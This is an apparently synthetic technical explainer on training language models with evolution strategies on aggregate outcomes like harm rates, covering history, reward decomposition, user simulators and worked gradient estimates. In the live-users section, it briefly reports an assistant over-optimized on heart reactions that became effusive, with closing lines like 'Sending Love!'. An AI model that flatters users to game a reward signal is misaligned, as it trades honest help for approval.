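# Evolution strategies and zeroth-order optimization for training large models on aggregate outcomes

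## Background: training on an outcome that belongs to many responses

Evolution strategies (ES) are methods that improve a system by scoring random variations of its settings and moving the settings towards the variations that scored better. They are a branch of zeroth-order (ZO) optimization, which improves parameters using only measured values of the objective, without computing its slopes. Engineering students in Berlin devised the first ES in the 1960s for wind tunnel experiments. Since 2023, several groups have applied ZO methods to large language models. One attraction is that these methods can train a model on an aggregate outcome, meaning a quantity measured over many interactions together, without anyone having to work out which response caused it.

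Suppose a small harm occurs in 1% of an assistant's conversations. For example, the user follows slightly wrong advice and loses an afternoon. The developer adjusts the model, and the true rate drops to 0.8%. No single conversation can reveal this change, because the old model already avoids harm in 99% of conversations and the new one only raises that to 99.2%. Over 1,000 conversations, the expected number of harms falls from ten to eight, but chance alone typically moves either count by about three. The improvement is worth having across millions of users, but it shows only in the rate of harm over many conversations.

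### Crediting responses

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A forward pass runs text through the function once to produce a set of probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a response takes roughly one forward pass per token. A policy is the model seen as a rule that produces a response to any input. Each setting of the weights defines one policy, so changing even a single weight gives a different policy with its own harm rate.

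Ordinary training relies on the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the objective changes per small change in that weight. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass backwards through the operations of the forward pass. It needs an unbroken chain of differentiable operations from the weights to the objective, and no such chain exists when the objective is an outcome like a user losing an afternoon.

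Reinforcement learning gets around the gap. The policy samples a response, a judge or measurement assigns it a number (the reward), and training raises the probability of the tokens in well-rewarded responses and lowers it for the others. Backpropagation can still compute the gradient because it differentiates the probabilities, not the reward. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) names proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the two predominant versions for language models. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy and usually trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and instead samples several responses to the same prompt, comparing each one's reward with those of the rest of the group.

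All of this requires credit assignment, which means working out how much each response or token contributed to an outcome. Suppose each response has a 1% chance of causing harm, and the reward is 1 without harm and 0 with it. Then 92% of GRPO groups of eight responses contain no harm, as do 74% of groups of 30. All the rewards in such a group are the same, so comparing them provides no training signal. Reinforcement learning can still learn from the remaining groups, but it is slow when harms are this rare. It has more difficulty when the harm isn't attributed to particular responses, for example when it is recorded as a daily count of complaints or builds up over a dozen replies. The developer must then guess how much each response contributed or give them all the same reward.

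### Scoring the policy

The alternative is to vary the model's weights at random. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) contrasts this parameter-space exploration, in which different policies produce the different behaviour, with most reinforcement learning for language models, which explores by sampling different outputs from one policy. In the running example, the developer adds a little random noise to every weight, lets the resulting model hold 1,000 conversations, and records its harm rate as its score. The developer repeats this with fresh noise for a few dozen models, then shifts the original weights towards the noise that went with lower harm rates. Each batch of conversations comes from a single policy, and the score applies to that policy as a whole, so the developer doesn't need to work out which response deserved it.

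*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains a model to judge its own knowledge. The reward depends on how the model's direct answer to a question relates to its separate answer about whether it knows, so neither output is good or bad alone. The paper presents this as the main obstacle to standard gradient-based learning and uses ES instead. That may overstate the difficulty, since a developer could give both outputs a joint reward and run reinforcement learning on the pair. But this workaround gets worse as the number of outputs behind one score grows, and there is a formula for how much worse.

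*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compares the variance of the gradient estimates from policy-gradient reinforcement learning and evolution strategies (ES). Both methods add noise to estimate a gradient they cannot compute directly. Policy-gradient methods add it to the actions, and ES adds it to the weights. In the simplest version of each, the variance of the estimate is roughly the variance of the total reward multiplied by the variance of a second term. For policy gradients, the second term is a sum over all T actions in an episode, so its variance grows almost linearly with T. For ES, the second term depends only on the noise in the weights, so its variance does not depend on T. If a single number scores 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, they are in effect one episode of 500,000 actions for reinforcement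 learning.

This argument assumes that both methods explore about equally and that any one action has little correlation with the reward. Practitioners can also shorten the effective T by discounting distant rewards or estimating expected reward with a second model, though Salimans and colleagues note that either remedy can bias the gradient estimate. If the developer can trace each harm to its conversation, the 1,000 conversations become 1,000 short episodes and T falls back to 500. ES also has a drawback that the formula doesn't make obvious. The formula's second term has one entry per weight, so its total variance grows with the number of weights. ES therefore has to divide credit among billions of weights instead of half a million tokens.

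### Notation

Five symbols recur in any account of the method. The example values for N and σ are those Qiu and colleagues used on a reasoning task, with models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | dimension | number of weights that receive noise | 7 billion |
| N | population | set of perturbed models in one training step, and its size | 30 |
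| M | cohort | set of interactions behind one perturbed model's score, and its size | 1,000 conversations |
| σ | perturbation scale | standard deviation of the random noise added to each weight | 0.001 |
| s | outcome noise | standard deviation of a model's measured score around its true expected score | 0.3 percentage points |

The population is the set of N models, not people, and the cohort is the set of M conversations used to score each model. One training step with these values uses N × M = 30,000 conversations. A larger cohort makes each model's score more accurate. For independent conversations with a 1% harm rate, the score's standard deviation is s = √(0.01 × 0.99 / M), which is 0.31 percentage points at M = 1,000 and 0.10 at M = 10,000. A larger population lets each step test more directions in weight space but doesn't change the accuracy of each score. The other standard deviation,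 σ, is chosen by the developer, whereas s depends on the cohort size and the harm rate.

### From the wind tunnel to neural networks

Scoring a whole configuration at once is the oldest part of the idea. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, date the decisive experiment to June 1964, when students at the Technical University of Berlin placed a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. The students changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new shape if it was no worse than the old one. Otherwise they went back to the old shape. This beat both changing one variable at a time and a stepwise version of gradient descent. Rechenberg (2000), one of the founders, reviews 14 applications in *Case studies in evolutionary experimentation and computation* and writes that the method works only when there is what he calls strong causality, which means roughly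 that similar settings give similar results.

*A Time Travel to the Early Theory of Evolution Strategies* recounts that Hans-Paul Schwefel had to answer two questions in his diploma thesis of March 1965: whether the evolution strategy was superior when there are many variables, and how it behaves under noise. These concerns arose almost at the start of the subject and still dominate it. Schwefel compared the strategy with an experimenter who estimates a gradient by hand, which takes at least n + 1 measurements per step for n variables, and several times as many if the measurements are noisy. On a simple slope with two variables, the evolution strategy was slightly ahead, advancing 0.342 of a step length per measurement against 0.333, and its lead widened as variables were added. Rechenberg's 1971 dissertation gave a less encouraging result. Beyer and Schwefel report that, on the test functions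 he analysed, the progress per iteration was inversely proportional to the number of variables.

A separate line of work began in control engineering. *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (Spall, 1992) addresses problems where only noisy measurements of the objective are available. The method measures the objective after shifting all parameters together in a random direction, and again after shifting them the opposite way, then uses the difference to estimate a slope for every parameter. Each step takes two measurements regardless of the number of parameters, while the classical method needs two per parameter. A later survey, *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998), describes an application that closely resembles the assistant's harm rate. The flow of vehicles through a road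 network depends on the timing of all its traffic signals and can't be divided into a share for each signal. Spall estimates that changing all the timings slightly at once would cut the time to find a good overall strategy from years or decades to several months. The evidence he cites includes realistic simulations of nine intersections in Manhattan.

Early evolution strategies kept the best candidates and threw the rest away. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) replaced the surviving candidates with a probability distribution over settings and moved that distribution in the direction of higher expected score. Bad samples also contribute, since a poor score is evidence for moving the other way. On problems with few variables, the method can also learn the distribution's shape through a full covariance matrix, but that matrix has d² entries for d variables,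 or 10¹⁸ for a billion weights. Salimans and colleagues kept the distribution but replaced the matrix with one fixed standard deviation, σ, for every weight.

Their paper, from OpenAI, brought the method to deep neural networks. They tested ES on 51 Atari games and compared it with the published results of A3C, an established reinforcement-learning algorithm. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Both methods used about the same amount of computation, although ES needed a billion frames of play and A3C needed 320 million. The main advantage of ES was speed, because perturbed networks can run on separate machines that exchange little more than their scores. A simulated humanoid that took 11 hours to learn to walk on one 18-core machine took 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. The method was also brittle. On some games, a randomly perturbed network tended to repeat one action whatever was on the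 screen, until the researchers added a form of normalization that made the network more sensitive to its input.

### Why billions of weights looked out of reach

Qiu and colleagues report that the networks in this earlier work had at most a few million weights, a thousandth as many as a modern language model. Few people expected the method to work at the larger scale, for good reasons. Schwefel's experimenter had to measure every slope separately, whereas backpropagation computes them all together. Salimans and colleagues estimate that leaving out backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation per episode. Training with backpropagation therefore yields d slopes for roughly the computation of three forward passes, while evaluating a perturbed model yields one number. Spall himself advised in 1998 using direct gradient information wherever it is conveniently and reliably available.

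Theoretical results supported the same conclusion. Salimans and colleagues acknowledge that for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps grows in proportion to the dimension. According to Qiu and colleagues, a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues found that the complexity of exploring in weight space grew with the square of the number of parameters, while that of exploring in action space grew with the fourth power of the episode's length. The analysis therefore did not always favour reinforcement learning, but with billions of parameters it clearly seemed to.

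Salimans and colleagues replied that the difficulty of the problem is what counts, and that it can be far lower than the number of weights suggests. If a linear model receives every input twice, with a separate weight for each copy, the parameter count doubles but the problem gets no harder. ES behaves as before once the noise and the learning rate are reduced to match. They also got slightly better results with larger networks than with smaller ones. The linear example proves that the number of parameters need not matter, but whether it matters for a particular language model is an empirical question. For some years hardly anyone tested it at full size, and researchers instead evolved a final layer of 325 parameters or an add-on module of at most 1,600.

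The return began in 2023 with MeZO, a memory-saving descendant of Spall's method for fine-tuning language models. Two years later, Qiu and colleagues perturbed every weight in models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a population of 30. They say earlier work, including that of Salimans and colleagues, used populations of 10,000 or more. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the Salimans population as 1,440, which is also the number of parallel workers in the Salimans study's largest run. Thirty is far smaller than either figure. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues went in the other direction, with populations of over a million.

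*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language model fine-tuning, every perturbed model can consistently score worse than its parent while the parent keeps improving. This is possible because the perturbed models' scores still differ, and averaging the perturbations, weighted by how harmful each one was, can give a direction that improves the parent. The finding contradicts an inference by Salimans and colleagues, who reasoned that because some perturbed networks must score better than others, a perturbation must occasionally beat the network it started from.

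## Turning an aggregate outcome into a score for a policy

ES can score a perturbed model by almost any outcome measured over a cohort. Only some of these outcomes can be split into rewards for individual responses, which reinforcement learning requires.

### Which outcomes divide into rewards

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid et al., 2026) gives an exact test for whether an objective reduces to standard reinforcement learning. The objective's expected value must always equal the expected value of some reward g(x, y), where g depends on the prompt x and the response y but not on the model's weights. The condition on the weights is essential because a reward for a single response can always be defined by averaging over what the other responses might have been, but that reward changes whenever the policy does.

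The table applies the test to an assistant. E is the expected value under the current policy, h is the harm in a conversation (0 or 1, or a severity), c is 1 if the assistant gets the user's task right, and a is its stated confidence.

| Kind of outcome | Example | Formula | Fixed reward per response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | harm rate | E[h] | Yes, −h |
| Ratio | harms per correctly completed task | E[h] / E[c] | No |
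| Correlation | agreement between confidence and correctness | Cov(a, c) / (SD(a) × SD(c)) | No |
| Threshold | chance of more than 15 harms in M conversations | P(h₁ + … + h_M > 15) | No, though −h often serves |
| Tail | average severity of the worst 1% of conversations | E[h × 1(h ≥ q)] / 0.01, with q the 99th percentile of h | No |
| Property of a set | chance that at least one of k answers is correct | E[F(x, y₁, …, y_k)] | No |
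| Delayed effect | share of users still active two weeks later | E[z], with z = 1 for an active user | Per user, not per response |

The harm rate is an average, so a developer who knows h for each conversation can give each one its own reward of −h. A daily complaint rate is also an average, but if nobody records which conversation led to which complaint, the developer can't compute each conversation's reward.

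No fixed reward per response works when the outcome is a ratio, but the developer can still use reinforcement learning by recalculating the reward at every step. Suppose the outcome is R, the assistant's harms per completed task, and let h and c be the numbers of harms and completed tasks from a single response. A small change in the weights shifts R in proportion to (change in E[h]) − R × (change in E[c]), so the correct reward for a response is R × c − h. At R = 0.02, a completed task adds 0.02 to the reward and a harm subtracts 1. If training halves R, a completed task adds only 0.01. The same method works for correlations and other smooth functions of averages.

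The same approach works for the worst 1% of conversations. A conversation gets zero reward if its severity is below the current 99th percentile, and a penalty that grows with the excess if it is above. Measuring this outcome is harder than dividing it among conversations, because only ten conversations in a cohort of 1,000 determine the score.

If conversations are independent, the chance of more than 15 harms in 1,000 falls whenever the harm rate falls, so the ordinary reward of −h leads to the same best policy as a threshold. The two objectives can favor different policies when harms arrive together, for instance because one news event prompts thousands of similar questions. A threshold score also gives ES little information. At a 1% harm rate, a cohort of 1,000 crosses this threshold about 5% of the time, and at 0.8% less than 1% of the time. Most members of a population of 30 would therefore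 get the same score, even though their raw harm counts would differ.

*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) scores a set of responses as a whole. Its objective is the expected value of F, which measures how useful k responses to one prompt are together. Its main example is pass@k, the probability that at least one of the k is correct. A correct response raises the score only if the other k − 1 are all wrong, so its value depends on how good the policy already is. With k = 8, the probability that the other seven are all wrong is 0.70 for a policy that is right 5% of the time and 0.008 for one that is right half the time.

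Orney and colleagues show that standard algorithms can still optimize such objectives. They sample more responses than a set needs, combine them into many overlapping sets, score each set and subtract the average score. Each response then receives the average result of the sets that contain it. They prove that this gives the correct gradient on average, up to a constant factor. Their own objective multiplies a set's average reward by the diversity of its reasoning strategies, and training on it raised pass@k by up to 20% on mathematical test sets. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which the model writes all its candidate answers in a single response, so the reward for the set becomes an ordinary reward for that response.

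These methods apply to a few answers to one prompt. Diversity across a user base, such as whether an assistant recommends the same three novels to everyone, involves thousands of responses to different people. Scoring overlapping sets still works in principle, but any one response would barely change a set's score.

Delayed effects, such as retention, are measured for each user. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts users of Meta's assistant as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day. If users don't influence each other, a developer could treat everything the assistant wrote to one user in that time as a single long episode with one reward. Even a two-week score can mislead. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models users who join and leave a recommendation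 service. It finds that a change can look beneficial in an A/B test (a randomized comparison of two versions) yet harm the service in the long run, because the test ends before the mix of users has settled.

So an outcome can fail the test of Orney and colleagues without ruling out reinforcement learning. Outcomes that nobody can trace to particular responses or users are a more serious obstacle to it. ES can use either kind, provided every perturbed model gets the same cohort size M, because the values of many of these formulas change with M. For example, the number of distinct novels recommended rises with the number of conversations.

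### A worked case: rewarding a model for knowing what it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, by Sangjun Park and three colleagues, is a useful test of how far ES is really needed. Their method, ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment), asks the model each trivia question twice, in separate contexts. One prompt asks for the answer. The other asks only whether the model knows the answer, to which it should reply Yes or No. The reward depends on both replies:

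| | Replies Yes | Replies No |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 |
| Incorrect answer | 0 | 1 |

The score gives one point for a correct answer and one point for a Yes or No that matches the answer's correctness. Without the first point, a model that answered wrongly and always replied No would also be rewarded. Each of the 750 training steps scored 32 perturbed models on 256 questions, for a total of about 6.1 million pairs of replies.

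Park and colleagues judge the result with a measure from psychology called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model replies Yes when its answer is correct, and the false alarm rate is how often it replies Yes when its answer is wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A model that replies Yes equally often in both cases gets a d′ of zero. Simple agreement is easier to inflate, since a model that answers 90% of questions correctly can reach 90% agreement by always replying Yes. Gemini 3 Flash, which replied Yes 96% of the time, had the highest agreement of the three commercial models compared (91%) but the lowest d′ (0.68).

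Training raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, from 0.29 to 1.02. The published percentages imply that the model replied Yes to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong before training, and to 71% and 31% afterward. Five trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights reached a d′ between 0.89 and 1.02, close to the 0.94 of GPT 5.2 and the 0.95 of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training also improved d′ on other collections of trivia questions and on invented facts that a model had just learned, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

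ESMA trains on the average of the points in the table, not on d′. The points for each question depend only on its pair of replies, so the score can be split by question. d′ is an aggregate outcome with no fixed reward per response, so a run that used it as the score would have better demonstrated what ES can do with an outcome that can't be split this way.

Park and colleagues nonetheless argue that gradient methods can't optimize this reward directly, because backpropagation can't compute a gradient across two separate passes through the model. Reinforcement learning doesn't need one, since it can give both replies the joint reward. The paper's own appendix shows that this works:

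| Method | d′, 1.5B model | d′, 3B model | Trivia accuracy, 3B model | Training time, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.20 | 0.29 | 35.7% | |
| PPO | 0.31 | 0.38 | 35.2% | 6.2 hours |
| GRPO | 0.70 | 0.87 | 35.0% | 16.3 hours |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 1.02 | 51.2% | 3.8 hours |

GRPO achieved 68% of ESMA's gain in d′ on the smaller model and 79% on the larger one. Park and colleagues conclude in the appendix that reinforcement learning is a viable direction here, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the main text. ESMA still has a fairly large practical advantage. It got better results in less than a quarter of GRPO's training time, and it preserved the newly learned invented facts, which both PPO and GRPO erased before d′ could improve. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since the reinforcement-learning runs used groups of only four responses and covered only three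 values of one setting.

### Fixed test sets and simulated users

The simplest source of scores is a fixed test set, such as ESMA's trivia questions. It takes few resources, involves no users, and lets every perturbed model answer the same questions. Qiu and colleagues also remove randomness from the answers by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so any difference between two scores comes from the weights.

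Greedy decoding is less suitable for measuring rare harms. Deployed assistants usually choose tokens partly at random, so a prompt might lead to harm once in a hundred attempts. Greedy decoding produces the same response to a prompt every time, so the score describes a different policy from the one users interact with. The greater limitation is that a test set can only cover outcomes that a program or judge can check immediately, which excludes outcomes such as a user losing an afternoon to bad advice.

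Simulated users make it possible to score a policy on whole conversations. The usual method is to prompt a second language model to play the user, but an assistant that scores well with such a simulator may not be one that people prefer. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same 3-billion-weight assistant with GRPO against different simulators, then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a role-playing model earned higher rewards during training, but people preferred it to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. Training with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages raised this to 58.1%. A larger simulator helped further if it had learned from real messages, but not if it was only playing a role.

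Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks that normally use a simulated one, and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, people scored 92.7 against each other and the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and seldom objected to mistakes, so they made the assistant look more successful than it was with people.

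For ES, inflated scores are harmless if the inflation is the same for every perturbed model, because the update depends only on differences between scores. A simulator that ranks the models wrongly is a problem, and the experiment by Suh and colleagues suggests that role-playing simulators do this. Errors are especially likely for rare outcomes. If a harm falls mostly on confused or impatient users, a simulator that rarely behaves like them will produce cohorts with almost no harm. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups behaviours into clusters and compares how often each occurs among real and simulated users.

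### Live users

Cursor uses reinforcement learning to train its coding model on real users. *Real-time RL for Composer* explains that this removes the errors a simulator introduces. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a language model with ES on outcomes from live users, or on any outcome measured across a whole user base.

The closest work on language models converts the outcome into a reward for each response. Han and colleagues wanted to improve users' satisfaction with Meta's assistant. They found that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model, so they used the heart emoji that users can attach to a response, although only about 0.1% of messages receive one. They trained a second model to predict these reactions and included its predictions in the reward. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most heavily optimized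 version received 28% more hearts. It also became more effusive, and over-optimization could lead to closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method, with a reward model trained on the aggregate performance of past advertisements. The researchers used clicks because purchases and other conversions were too rare and noisy.

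Recommendation systems come closer to scoring a whole policy. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly adjusts a recommender's strategies and parameters in response to live A/B tests, and reports a 4.8% increase in the value of goods sold on a short-video shopping service. These tests score whole policies, but an agent proposes each change by drawing on past strategies, and the changes don't change a language model's weights. In *EvoRec* (2026), agents made 50 rounds of changes using recorded data, and only the resulting system went into a seven-day live test, with 20% of users in each group.

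The time required may explain why nobody has gone further. Each ES step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps have to run one after another. If the outcome takes 14 days to appear, 500 steps take 7,000 days, or about 19 years, even if all 30 perturbed models in each step are tested at once. To fit 500 steps into a year, the outcome must arrive within about 17 hours. Cursor produces a new version of its model every five hours, but only with signals that appear almost immediately. At that pace, 500 steps would take 104 days.

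A developer could start a new population every day without waiting for earlier results. The 500 steps would then take under a year and a half, but each update would rely on scores from a model two weeks out of date. Another option is to use an early signal that predicts the delayed one. In Han and colleagues' data, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts among first-day reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. This correlation among users doesn't show that a model that earns more hearts will retain more people.

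Training this way also puts users at risk. With 30 perturbed models per step and 1,000 conversations each, 500 steps expose users to 15,000 different models over 15 million conversations. Developers normally test a model before releasing it, and here they would have to test 30 per step. Suppose the perturbed models, which can all be worse than their parent, cause harm in 1.5% of conversations, compared with 1% for the parent. Training then causes 75,000 additional harms. If the finished model lowers the rate to 0.8%, it takes 37.5 million conversations to prevent as many harms as training added. A large service might reach that number quickly, but the users who benefit may not be the ones who bore the risk.

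The design in *EvoRec* is more realistic for slow or harmful outcomes. It runs the many steps of the search on recorded or simulated interactions and uses live users only for a few tests of finished candidates. Those tests can also show whether the simulated scores ranked the candidates correctly.

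## One training step, worked through

Once every perturbed model has a score, ES converts these few dozen scores into a change for each of several billion weights. It uses a mathematical identity to estimate slopes from the scores alone, even where the score itself has no slope.

### Smoothing the objective

Let θ stand for the list of all d weights and R(θ) for the score of the policy they define, with higher scores being better. For the assistant, R could be the share of conversations without harm. Let ε stand for a list of d independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a perturbed model has weights θ + σε. ES does not directly improve R(θ). It improves the average score of the models it might draw around θ:

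J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

Salimans and colleagues describe J as the original objective with a Gaussian blur. To find its gradient, written ∇J, let z = θ + σε be one possible set of perturbed weights. J adds up R(z) over every possible z, weighted by p(z), the probability density of drawing z from a normal distribution centered on θ. Moving θ doesn't change the score of any particular z, only how likely ES is to draw it. The derivative therefore acts on p(z) alone. For a normal distribution, the slope of p(z) with respect to θ is p(z) × (z − θ)/σ², which equals p(z) × ε/σ. Substituting this gives:

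∇J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε) × ε] / σ

A developer estimates the right-hand side by multiplying each model's noise by its score, averaging over the population and dividing by σ. The formula doesn't contain a derivative of R, so R can have jumps and flat stretches, or come from a count of complaints. R only needs a finite average, which any rate between 0 and 1 has.

An example with a single weight shows how averaging removes a jump. Suppose the assistant gives bad advice when the weight is below a threshold and good advice when it is above. R jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its slope doesn't show which way to move the weight. J is the probability that the perturbed weight lands above the threshold. With σ = 0.001 and the weight 0.001 too low, J is 16%, and it rises smoothly as the weight increases. But smoothing helps only near the threshold. If the weight is 0.005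 too low, only one perturbation in about 3.5 million crosses the threshold, and a population of 30 will almost certainly produce 30 identical scores.

Greedy decoding creates jumps like this throughout weight space, because the output changes abruptly whenever one token overtakes another as the most probable. Sampling tokens at random makes the expected score smooth but adds noise to the measured score. The identity still holds, because measurement errors that average zero for every perturbed model don't change the average of the estimate, although they make any single estimate less accurate.

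### Three forms of the estimate

| Form | What ES averages |
|---|---|
| One-sided | R(θ + σε) × ε / σ |
| Baseline-subtracted | [R(θ + σε) − b] × ε / σ |
| Antithetic | [R(θ + σε) − R(θ − σε)] × ε / (2σ) |

The one-sided form is right on average but noisy. If 99% of conversations are harmless, it multiplies every model's noise by roughly 0.99, while the useful differences between models may be only 0.002. The result is almost entirely an average of random noise. Subtracting a baseline b from every score removes the shared 0.99 without biasing the estimate, because ε averages zero and so does any constant times ε. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the gap between the two forms shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a population of 30 does little to close it.

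The baseline can be the unperturbed model's score or the population's mean score. Because the mean includes each model's own score, using it multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, a reduction of about 3% when N is 30. A slightly larger step makes up for this.

The antithetic form scores two models, one with the noise added to θ and one with the same noise subtracted. The difference between their scores, divided by 2σ, approximates the slope of the objective along the direction ε. Multiplying this slope by ε gives each weight a gradient estimate proportional to its perturbation. The slope changes the two scores in opposite directions, but curvature changes both by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the effect of curvature.

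Spall's method from control engineering is almost the same calculation. It estimates the slope for weight i as

[y(θ + cΔ) − y(θ − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ)

where y is a noisy measurement, Δ is the random direction and c is the size of the perturbation. Spall divides by each entry of Δ, whereas ES multiplies by it. If every entry is +1 or −1, the two operations give the same answer. With normal noise, division would produce enormous slopes whenever an entry fell near zero, and Spall's conditions on Δ rule such distributions out. He also usually shrinks c as the search goes on, so that the estimate approaches the slope of the objective itself. Salimans and colleagues, by contrast, saw no benefit from adjusting σ during training.

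Pairing uses twice as many measurements per direction, so it isn't automatically better. Spall (1997), in *A One-measurement Form of Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*, compared how many measurements the two versions need to reach the same accuracy. In theory, the one-measurement version can need fewer in total, for instance when the loss at the optimum is zero. In his simulations with five parameters it sometimes did, but from some starting points it diverged while the paired version converged. He recommended pairs for most problems, with the main exception being systems that might change between the two measurements. A developer scoring models on live users could avoid that problem by running both members of a pair at the same time.

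### An example with three weights

Suppose a model has only three weights, its score is 5, and the true gradient is (2, −1, 0). Raising the first weight slightly increases the score, raising the second lowers it, and changing the third makes no difference. The developer scores two antithetic pairs with σ = 0.1. This example uses hand-picked directions to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Direction ε | Score at θ + σε | Score at θ − σε | Slope along ε | Slope × ε |
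|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 5.2 | 4.8 | 2 | (2, 0, 2) |
| (0, 1, −1) | 4.9 | 5.1 | −1 | (0, −1, 1) |

Averaging the last column gives an estimate of (1, −0.5, 1.5). The first two signs are right, but the largest entry is for the third weight, which has no effect. Raising the first weight helps and raising the second hurts. The third weight happened to rise with the first and fall when the second rose, so its estimate increased both times.

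The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.60, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. More pairs usually improve the estimate, but by varying amounts. A third pair along (1, −1, −1) would raise the cosine to 0.98 and cancel the spurious entry, while one along (1, 1, 0) would raise it only to 0.63.

A small step along even the poor estimate raises the score, at a rate of 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) + 0 × 1.5 = 2.5. This rate equals the average of the squared slopes, (4 + 1)/2, which can't be negative. An antithetic estimate therefore never points downhill if the scores are exact and σ is small, but noise in the scores removes this guarantee.

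Now suppose the objective has a sharp peak near θ, and curvature lowers all four scores by 0.3, to 4.9, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8. All four are now worse than the unperturbed model's 5. Both members of each pair lose the same amount, so the antithetic estimate doesn't change, and a small enough step along it still improves the model. This is a small example of the paradox that Dailey and colleagues reported in language models.

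Curvature affects the other forms differently. The table gives the cosine between each form's estimate and the true gradient. The forms without pairs use only the two models at θ + σε.

| Form | Models scored | Without curvature | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 2 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Baseline: unperturbed score | 3 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Baseline: population mean | 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Antithetic | 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

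The population mean is the safer baseline here because subtracting it removes any drop in score that all the perturbed models share, while subtracting the unperturbed score leaves that drop in place. The mean can't remove the effect of curvature that lowers some models' scores more than others', but pairing does.

### The algorithm of Qiu and colleagues

Qiu and colleagues use the form with the population mean as its baseline. One of their test tasks is Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For all seven models they trained on it, they used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and a learning rate α of 0.0005. Each training step goes as follows:

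1. **Sample seeds.** The program draws 30 random seeds, one for each perturbed model. A random number generator always produces the same noise from the same seed, so the program can store the seeds instead of 30 lists of billions of numbers.
2. **Perturb.** For each seed, the program generates the noise εₙ and adds 0.001 × εₙ to the weights.
3. **Score.** The perturbed model answers the training problems with greedy decoding, and its rewards give one score, Rₙ. The program then subtracts the same noise to recover the original weights.
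4. **Normalize.** The program converts each score to a z-score, Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the 30 scores.
5. **Update.** The program regenerates each model's noise from its seed and adds α × Zₙ × εₙ / N to the weights.

Training used 200 problems and lasted 500 steps. If every perturbed model answers every problem at each step, the total is 3 million responses. The test used a separate set of 2,000 problems.

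Qiu and colleagues normalize the scores to keep their scale consistent across steps and tasks, so the same learning rate can work whether the scores differ by 0.002 or by 200. Salimans and colleagues instead replace the scores with their ranks, which limits the influence of outliers. They also found that using ranks made ES less likely to fall into local optima early in training.

The choice between z-scores and ranks matters when one model scores very differently from the rest. Suppose five perturbed assistants cause 8, 9, 10, 11 and 42 harms in 1,000 conversations each. If fewer harms count as better, their z-scores are 0.61, 0.54, 0.46, 0.38 and −1.99. The update mostly moves away from the fifth model's perturbation and hardly distinguishes the other four. Evenly spaced ranks would give 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25 and −0.5. Ranks are the better choice if the 42 harms came from a single bad day,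 but if the perturbation really does quadruple the harm, they discard the evidence of how much worse it is. Ranks also change the objective, because ES then improves a model's expected position among the perturbed models instead of its expected harm rate.

The update also omits the factor 1/σ that appears in the gradient formula. Qiu and colleagues describe this as absorbing a constant into the learning rate to simplify the calculation. Normalizing the scores is another reason to drop the factor. When σ is small and the scores are accurate, the spread of scores across the population is proportional to σ, so dividing by that spread already cancels σ. Dividing by σ again would double the step whenever the developer halved σ. The short code sample that Salimans and colleagues published divides by both, so its learning rate needs readjusting whenever σ changes. For Countdown, α is half of σ,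 and Qiu and colleagues kept the same ratio in their main experiments on concise answers and mathematics.

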